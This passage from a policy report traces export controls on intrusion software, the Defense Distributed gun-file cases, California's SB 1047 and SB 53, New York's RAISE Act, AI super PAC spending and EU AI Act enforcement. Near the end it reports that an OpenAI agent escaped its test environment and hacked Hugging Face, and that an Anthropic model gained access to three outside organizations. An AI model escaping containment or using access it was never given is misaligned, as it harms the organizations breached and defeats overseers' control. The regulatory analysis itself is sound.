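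Opponents disagreed about how much of this was the bureau's fault. EFF argued that the British version of the same agreement did not affect vulnerability reporting and that BIS had gone further than Wassenaar required. The security companies Symantec and FireEye also objected to the Wassenaar definition. Just Security warned that the line between intrusion software and the programs needed to run it was unclear. Even Privacy International, which had campaigned for controls, found in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the draft wording lacked clear protection for research, although it maintained that nobody had intended to control exploits.

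### Renegotiation and the narrower rule

BIS received almost 300 comments. Volunteers helped write the submission from the security company Immunity in a shared online document (Aitel 2015). The law did not require BIS to ask for comments, because rules involving military and foreign affairs are exempt from the usual procedure. If BIS had issued a final rule immediately, companies would have had to fight a control already in force.

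Members of the House oversight committee criticized the draft too, and the Commerce Department withdrew it. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote that the United States would ask Wassenaar to remove the intrusion-software controls. The other Wassenaar members refused that December and accepted only minor wording changes, as SecurityWeek reported. Members of Congress from both parties urged the new Trump administration to keep trying, as did a coalition of companies and the software industry's trade association, BSA (2017). Security researcher Katie Moussouris joined the talks as one of two outside technical experts and later described the work in *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, published in The Hill.

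In December 2017 the members agreed to three main changes. They narrowed the control on software and equipment from anything designed to operate or communicate with intrusion software to products for its "command and control." They exempted know-how exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and they excluded products that only deliver software updates. Under the new wording, the Boston researcher could send the German manufacturer a full explanation without a license. Moussouris told CyberScoop that researchers doing such work no longer had to worry about needing one. Hinck was more cautious because the definition of intrusion software was still broad and might cover legitimate tools used for other purposes.

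BIS took almost four more years to write the change into US law. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) contains the interim rule, which added the tools to the Commerce Control List but also created a license exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. The exception lets companies export to most countries without applying. It does not cover:

- countries under the strictest US embargoes;
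- government customers in a longer list of countries, with some allowances for Israel, Taiwan and Cyprus;
- private customers in countries such as China and Russia, unless they are on a list of favored customers or the export serves vulnerability disclosure or incident response;
- any customer, if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission.

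The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule in *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021). The rule did tighten controls, since the United States had never put the 2013 entries into force, but it was far narrower than the 2015 draft.

This time BIS received 12 comments. One company complained that it would have to find out whether a foreign bug hunter worked for a government before talking to them. BIS kept the requirement, arguing in the Federal Register (2022) that governments could otherwise obtain tools through people acting for them. The burden appears modest for products in existing categories, based on the bureau's figures. Companies made 980 shipments worth $39 million in those categories in 2020, and 120 of the shipments would have needed a license under the new rule. No comparable records existed for the new intrusion-software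 categories.

It is less clear that the control hinders the spyware trade. The European Union added intrusion software to its own control list in 2015, but Hinck notes that reports continued of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators. A license requirement lets a government approve a sale as well as stop it.

### The Liberator files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas organization led by Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told Wilson to take the files down while it decided whether they were technical data under its arms-export rules. The department treated posting a file online as an export. Wilson complied, but by the organization's count people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites.

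Defense Distributed sued in 2015 together with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. They argued, among other things, that the department was restraining speech before publication. A district judge declined to suspend the restriction during the case, and in 2016 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld that decision by two votes to one. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech. It reasoned that waiting would only delay the company, whereas files posted in the meantime would stay online permanently. Opponents of open-weight models now make much the same argument.

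The State Department then reversed its position and, in a June 2018 settlement, agreed to let the company publish and to pay part of its legal costs. The Trump administration was already planning to move most civilian firearms from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. Washington and several other states sued the State Department on July 30, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the permission the next day. In November 2019 the judge set the permission aside because the department had not given Congress the required notice or justified its change of position.

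The injunction applied to online publication, and the company could still distribute the files within the United States by other means. Judge Krause (2026) recounts in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the company mailed the files to customers on USB drives and memory cards from August to November 2018.

In January 2020 the two departments issued rules for the move to Commerce. Because the EAR exclude published software, anyone would have been able to remove a gun file from control by posting it online. After states and other commenters objected, BIS added an exception to that exclusion. A file posted online remains under the EAR if it is ready to insert into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool and someone can use it to produce a firearm, or its frame or receiver. The exception does not apply to printed books, so they remain outside the EAR, as they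 were when MIT Press published PGP.

States sued again, and in March 2020 a judge blocked the transfer of the gun files to Commerce. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit voted two to one in April 2021 to lift that injunction. It held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing these decisions under ordinary administrative law. That ruling may matter for AI models because BIS would probably rely on the same 2018 export-control act if it wrote an exception for published weights, though developers could still bring constitutional claims.

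Defense Distributed resumed distributing the files online in 2020 and still offers them, but it screens visitors. It turns away people outside the United States and people in New Jersey without a federal firearms license.

### When code counts as speech

According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), New Jersey's attorney general sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in 2018, and the state legislature then made it a crime to distribute gun-printing files to anyone in the state who is not a licensed manufacturer. The company sued, and the courts spent years deciding where to hear the case. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit ruled that a Texas judge should not have sent the claims to New Jersey and ordered the judge to ask for them back, but the New Jersey court declined to return them.

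On February 12, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled for the state. Defense Distributed had argued that all code is speech, relying on the encryption cases of Bernstein and Junger. Krause, writing for a unanimous panel, agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but held that courts may not assume it does. Whoever claims protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. A court should ask:

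- whether the file is source code, object code or something else;
- how people use it;
- who is communicating with whom;
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, to express an idea or both;
- what it communicates, if anything.

In *Junger* the Sixth Circuit had compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Krause rejected the comparison because music is always expressive, while some code only makes a machine do something. Borrowing an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, Krause observed that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach bank robbery, but that this does not make the robbery protected speech.

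Krause also drew on *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which concerned a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that programmers communicate through code, including object code, but upheld a ban on distributing the program because the law was aimed at what the program did. Under this reasoning, a court can uphold a restriction on distributing code even when it recognizes the code as speech.

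Krause did not decide whether gun files are speech. Defense Distributed had listed many kinds of file, some of them plain text about firearms law, without explaining which ones could program a printer or what each one expressed. The company had refused the district court's invitation to add details. Everytown Law, which supports gun control, presented the decision as finding no constitutional barrier to regulating such files. The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* more accurately describes it as a ruling on what this company had put in its complaint. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the decision may help technology companies, since it confirms that expressive code can have protection.

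The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", citing disagreement among appeals courts. The Court told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, September 25, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). Even if the company wins, the Court might only send the case back to a lower court.

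If other courts adopt Krause's test, a developer who challenges a ban on publishing model weights will need evidence of what the weights communicate. The developer could call researchers as witnesses to testify that they study weights to learn how a model works. The government would answer that most people who download a model only want to run it.

### Why the outcomes differed

The 2015 draft was hard to repair because attackers and defenders use the same techniques. Negotiators had to add exemptions for particular purposes, but nobody can tell from an exploit alone why someone is sending it. The gun exception covers a narrower kind of file, and few businesses need to post one for foreigners. Its boundary is still a matter of degree, because common software can turn many ordinary design files into printer instructions. A rule against AI models that are good at finding software flaws would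 have the same problem as the intrusion-software draft. Security researchers protested again in June 2026, against the order on Anthropic's models.

The opponents of the draft also had unusual advantages. The government depends on security companies to protect its networks, and they could name the everyday work that the rule would stop. Most of them could accept a control on spyware if it did not restrict research, which made a compromise with human rights groups possible. Defense Distributed, by contrast, wanted to publish without any restriction. It got the State Department to agree in 2018, but the states had the money and legal standing to sue, and they kept the files under control after the federal government stopped defending the restriction. The 2020 exception was a victory for people who wanted a stricter rule.

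Wassenaar's need for unanimity also kept the intrusion-software control unchanged for a while. The United States agreed to the wording in 2013 and then needed two years of talks to change it. A government that commits to an international control on AI models might find mistakes in it equally slow to correct.

Defense Distributed's screening shows that an identifiable publisher will check its visitors if the law requires it, which is a useful precedent for restricting downloads of model weights. But the controls did not remove the copies people had made in 2013, and nobody has measured how many would-be gun makers they deterred. Gun files are also easier to pass on than the weights of a leading open model because they are far smaller.

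## California's vetoed bill on powerful models and what passed instead

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a very powerful AI model if it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The bill, by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, made no distinction between customers at home and abroad, so it was not an export control. It covered both hosted and open-weight models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California and New York have since adopted laws that make developers publish how they manage the same risks but let them decide whether to release a model.

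### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the thresholds for operations, but the dollar amounts would only have followed inflation, so the agency could not have extended the law to cheaply trained models.

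The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on that scale by a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer's duties followed the life of the model:

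1. Before training, it had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for dangers and when it would order a shutdown.
2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model.
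3. After release, it had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

The bill did not require an official to approve a release in advance. The developer judged the risk, and the attorney general could sue if that judgment looked wrong. A court could order the company to stop even before anyone came to harm. Fines applied only if a violation hurt people or property, involved theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that meant $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider how its protocol compared with those of companies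 with similarly powerful models.

The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to cut off that customer's access.

### Open weights under the bill

Developers of open-weight models feared that the bill would require them to shut down copies outside their control and hold them responsible for what strangers did to those copies. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that the bill made the creator responsible for "the whole chain of innovation" (*Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024). The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open development, predicted that startups would have to rely more on proprietary systems.

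The first fear no longer applied to the final text, which defined a full shutdown as stopping training and the copies "controlled by a developer". That excluded copies that other people had downloaded. The cost threshold also exempted most startups and universities.

The second fear was better founded. The bill required a developer to consider "derivatives" of its model before release, including unmodified copies on other people's computers. The protocol had to explain how the tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. The bill also voided license terms that passed the developer's own liability on to downloaders.

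These provisions would have made the same standard harder to meet with open weights. A company hosting its model could have argued that refusals and monitoring kept the risk reasonable. But downloaders can cheaply remove refusals, so a company that published weights would have had to show that even without refusals, the model could not materially help anyone cause a critical harm.

The bill would probably have stopped few releases in 2024. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and even Anthropic (2024), which wanted legislation, wrote that July that most existing systems could not yet cause such harm. Surman's warning that the bill would shut out people who build on open models therefore exaggerated its immediate effect. But the bill would have limited the publication of weights more as models became more capable.

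### Who fought over it

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks, backed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's models.

A coalition letter, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". On this view, the law should punish the person who commits the crime, not the toolmaker. Anthropic replied that a laptop manufacturer cannot prevent a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, but a developer can train a model to refuse, and so has a duty to try. This argument is stronger for hosted models than for open ones.

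Anthropic nevertheless opposed the bill as it stood in July. It argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so a state agency might prescribe the wrong ones. It wanted companies to write their own protocols, and the state to enforce honesty about them and hold a company liable if a poor protocol contributed to an actual catastrophe. Wiener accepted part of this in August. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported that he removed a new regulatory agency, the Frontier Model Division, and the penalties for perjury. He also replaced a demand for "reasonable assurance" of safety with one for reasonable care, and limited the fines that the state could seek before any harm occurred. He kept the bar on unreasonably risky releases, the checks on cloud customers, and the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic had wanted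 to extend to 15 days.

On August 21 Dario Amodei wrote to the governor that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was "not certain of this". Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI thought the amendments placated a few leading companies and did little for universities and open-source developers.

Eight California Democrats in the US House, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill. They argued that methods for testing AI risks were "still in their infancy", that the bill neglected existing harms such as deepfakes, and that developers could not fully control how people used open software. Four days later, after the amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly speaker that the bill's basic design still had substantial problems. These letters probably made a veto easier for Newsom, since members of his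 own party had objected as well as companies.

The bill still passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

Both sides also cited polls. Surveys by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found that most Californians supported the bill. A survey for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found more opponents than supporters. Each survey described the bill in terms that suited its sponsor, and few respondents probably knew much about it beforehand, so the results are poor evidence of how firmly voters held either view.

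### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to defining dangerous models by cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not dispute the danger or the state's right to act, and he did not mention open-weight models. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

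Senator Wiener's office protested that the governor had faulted the bill for doing both too little and too much. The two objections are consistent if Newsom wanted rules based on how people use a model, but the law he signed a year later is not based on use either.

Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each house. In the Assembly that meant 54 votes, six more than the bill had received.

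### What became law

Newsom asked a group of researchers for advice, and their report shaped Senate Bill 53, which he signed on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the full text. New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June. The June version, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), still barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

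Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Her stated reason was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. The replacement, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of its language from California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

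| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, plus some models distilled from these | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the main duties | Any developer of a covered model | Developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training computing | Developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
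| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed with a published report | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed with a published report and a filing with the state |
| Safety plan | Published; the state can challenge its adequacy | Published; the company must follow it | Published; must reduce risk appropriately | Published; the company must follow it |
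| Shutdown | Required for copies the developer controls | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
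| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | No | No | No |

SB 53 kept the threshold that Newsom had criticized. It still selects models by computing power, regardless of where they are used, although a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year. The legislature dropped the bar on release, the shutdown duty, the annual audit, the checks on cloud customers and the larger fines. New York dropped its own bar on release and cut its fines by 90 percent. The obligations on companies were evidently a bigger obstacle than the choice of threshold. SB 53 is closer to what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024 than to the bill Newsom vetoed. It includes the 15-day deadline Anthropic had proposed, but not the liability for catastrophes.

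The change was large for open-weight developers. Both laws define deployment to include making a model available for copying and modification, so publishing weights triggers the same reports as launching a hosted service. But neither law requires developers to prove that a model stays safe after others modify it. The duty to protect weights from theft applies only to "unreleased" weights, which implies that a company may release them.

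A weaker limit remains, because a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own published safety plan. If the plan rules out releasing weights above some level of danger, the developer has to comply. But it can change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York requires large developers to have a current disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in the state. Although this resembles a license, the statement mostly covers ownership and contact details, and the law gives the state no power to reject a model as dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. A more important provision lets the new state office require additional reports without going back to the legislature.

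In both states, the legislature voted by a wide margin to bar dangerous releases, and the governor then blocked or removed the ban. Companies that had failed to persuade the legislature could still stop the ban by persuading the governor.

### The campaign for federal preemption

A company can also escape state rules if Congress overrides them, which lawyers call preemption. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* noted that Congress was considering a block on state AI laws when the RAISE Act passed in June 2025. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal, a ten-year moratorium, from a budget bill.

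In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation. Hochul signed the RAISE Act shortly afterward, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the act in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration would need a favorable ruling or a new statute. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) suggests that New York may have strengthened its position by covering only models with some connection to the state.

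California's law does not apply where federal law preempts it. For now, one argument for preemption, that companies face a confusing patchwork of state laws, is weaker because the California and New York statutes are similar. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes them as the beginnings of a state-led national approach in the absence of federal legislation.

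### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides also formed super PACs for the November 2026 congressional elections. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, funded largely by an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors, wanted light national rules in place of state ones. Public First supported candidates who favored stronger safeguards, and Anthropic gave $20 million to that side.

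In The Intercept, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) tracked the spending. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to the summary of the figures in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Of this, $21.3 million went toward supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for a US House seat in Manhattan. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher.

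This was the industry's clearest success, but it is hard to interpret because both sides spent money and a primary involves many other issues. Lasher is also listed directly after Bores among the Assembly members who introduced the RAISE Act, so if the spending did defeat Bores, it replaced one sponsor of the law with another. Bores said the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

Leading the Future was more cautious afterward. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on general election races, and its network still held $34 million in cash. Only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. The network also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group says this violated disclosure rules.

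Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits voter anger over AI data centers with helping them in key races. The AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed were defeated, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs spent a combined $250 million, and most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). The super PACs could still advertise high win rates because they had also supported many candidates in safe seats.

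Some campaigns criticized opponents for having the AI industry's financial support. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with ads about holding technology companies to account, including one in North Carolina that attacked a Republican for having AI super PAC support. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and drew a conclusion from its count that favored its cause. But candidates usually test a message before they pay to broadcast it, so the ads suggest that their pollsters found voters receptive. The ads don't show that voters support any particular law, and many were about data centers and the cost of living.

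These results show that heavy spending did not reliably elect the industry's candidates. It may still have had an effect, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without it. Republicans had a bad year, which would have hurt the super PACs' Republican candidates whether or not the ads worked. Election results also cannot show whether a state legislator decided against introducing a bill after watching two networks spend $21.3 million on the Bores race.

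## The European Union's rules and exemption for open models

Unlike California and New York, the European Union has a law, the AI Act, that lets officials take a model off the market without first going to court. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on models through its AI Office.

The AI Act aims to improve the EU's internal market while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, according to the current text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It applies to any developer that supplies a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. It does not control exports, so it does not stop a French company from supplying a model to customers in Brazil.

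### Duties and the 10²⁵ threshold

The act covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

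Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold. The guidelines accept estimates with a 30 percent margin of error, so the true figure for such a model could be above the threshold.

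A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training has not finished. It must then test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It does not need the Commission's approval to release the model.

A developer can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, a standard that rises as those models improve. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, and safeguards do not count as a reason for exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It may need to do so for distilled models, because their developers do not have to count the computing used to train the original model.

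### What open models are excused from

Under *Article 53* in the European Commission's edition of the act, some open-weight developers have fewer duties. The table also includes the duty to appoint a representative in the EU, which is in a separate article.

| Duty | Model without a qualifying open license | Qualifying open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
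| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for developers based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification, risk testing, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

The exemption thus mostly reduces paperwork, and it does not cover the models most likely to worry a government. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that transparency and an open license are not enough to exempt a model with systemic risk.

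To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a license that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a license does not qualify if it allows only research or requires companies with many users to sign a separate agreement. Meta's Llama licenses have required such an agreement from companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The developer may sell optional support but may not charge for the model itself. The license may exclude uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the limits are proportionate.

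The guidelines also let a developer verify downloaders' identities as long as it does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. A developer that refused foreign users to comply with another country's export controls might therefore lose the exemption.

### The fight over the text in late 2023

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. After the success of ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to impose duties on these models, then called "foundation models", including those with open licenses. That autumn Spain, which chaired the talks among member governments, worked on a compromise with stricter rules for the most powerful models.

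France, Germany and Italy then objected to any binding rules for the models themselves, and on November 10 Parliament's negotiators left a meeting early. In a joint paper later that month, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish standard descriptions of their models, and nobody would face penalties at first. The governments argued that the danger lies in how people use a model, an argument opponents of California's SB 1047 also made a year later.

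Two young companies had pressed for this outcome. One was Mistral, a Paris developer of open-weight models. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was an adviser and shareholder. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the law should regulate products, not the underlying technology. The other, Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, made a similar case and had just announced a large investment from German companies including Bosch and SAP. The French and German governments' position closely matched the companies', but this does not prove that lobbying produced it, since both governments already wanted national companies able to compete with American ones.

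Parliament's negotiators refused to drop binding rules. They argued that without such rules, smaller European companies would bear the responsibility for products built on models they could not inspect. AI scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, and civil-society groups warned that self-regulation would not protect the public.

Negotiators reached a deal on December 8. Parliament kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and penalties for breaking them. The three governments won much lighter duties for models below the threshold, an open-source exemption that Parliament's June text had lacked, and a code of practice that companies could follow to show compliance. The threshold also suited Mistral, because probably only one or two models, including GPT-4, exceeded it at the time. French President Emmanuel Macron still complained days later that Europe would regulate things it no longer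 produced.

In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a new flagship model whose weights it did not publish. Some members of Parliament felt misled, because Mistral had presented itself as Europe's independent, open alternative to the American companies. Mistral later accepted the compromise at least in part. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that it committed to the code of practice in July 2025. Developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, so the code emphasizes safeguards and documentation beforehand.

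### Powers since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In July 2026 the EU postponed the act's main rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or later. It did not delay enforcement against model developers (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

The European Commission can now demand information, test models and fine developers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini, quoted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is enough for a fine. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can ask for the same access as the developer's employees, including access to the weights and source code. They can also make the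 developer switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity.

Under *Article 93* in the European Commission's edition of the act, the Commission may request, where "necessary and appropriate", that a developer "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The act allows a fine for refusing. The EU AI Act Newsletter, summarizing Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as steps for extreme cases.

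The implementing regulation goes further by letting the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer broke the law. This is the closest European equivalent to a sudden American order, although the Commission must point to a breach of the act. The power may be open to legal challenge. The regulation is based on two provisions that let the Commission set the detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and a developer could argue that neither allows it to create a new emergency power.

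There is no public record, as of early December 2026, of the Commission restricting, withdrawing or recalling any model.

### Downloaded copies and distant developers

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a commercial developer that uploads a model for download in the EU places it on the market, even if the download is free. If a laboratory in China with no office in Europe posts the weights of a systemic-risk model on the download site Hugging Face, the laboratory is therefore the responsible provider, not Hugging Face. It must meet the full set of duties and appoint a representative in the EU.

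If the Commission asked a laboratory to withdraw an open model, the laboratory could delete the download page but not the copies already downloaded, and Article 93 gives the Commission no power over the people who hold them. The act defines "recall" only for AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots. Recall there means returning the product or disabling its use, neither of which is possible for a weights file on someone else's computer.

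The model rules also don't apply to most people who modify a copy. Under the guidelines, they become responsible as providers only if they use more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model at the threshold, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than anyone needs to stop it from refusing harmful requests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of versions on Hugging Face with safeguards deliberately removed, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

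If the laboratory ignored the Commission and had no money or staff in Europe, a fine would be hard to collect. The laboratory could also try to avoid the act by clearly barring distribution and use of its model in the EU. If another company still built the model into a product for Europeans, that company would take on the provider's duties, and the Commission could enforce the act against it. The Commission's powers therefore work best against companies that sell hosted access in Europe or need European business customers.

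Developers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain those models if doing so would be impossible or disproportionately difficult.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported in September that the Commission had begun by asking some unnamed developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as subjects of an inquiry into AI agents that had hacked outside organizations during the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three other organizations.

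Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On October 9 the Office's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on loss of control over models.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. They had not opened by December 6, when *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

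The main legal obstacle is the act's research exemption, which covers testing before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests. The Commission could argue that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", though an accidental escape does not fit that phrase well. It has a better argument in the guidelines, which treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run and require developers to assess its risks throughout. If either company later sold the model involved, or had already released an earlier version of it, the Commission could say that this duty covered the tests as well. No court has yet decided whether the guidelines can narrow the exemption in this way.

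### Why Europe has the power and may hesitate to use it

European authorities could already order unsafe toys and machines off the market, and the act treats AI models similarly, borrowing its vocabulary from those rules. A US agency would have to interpret an export statute broadly to do the same, and American courts have a strong presumption against restraining publication in advance. The act's drafters faced neither obstacle. EU law also protects expression, but it accepts proportionate limits more readily.

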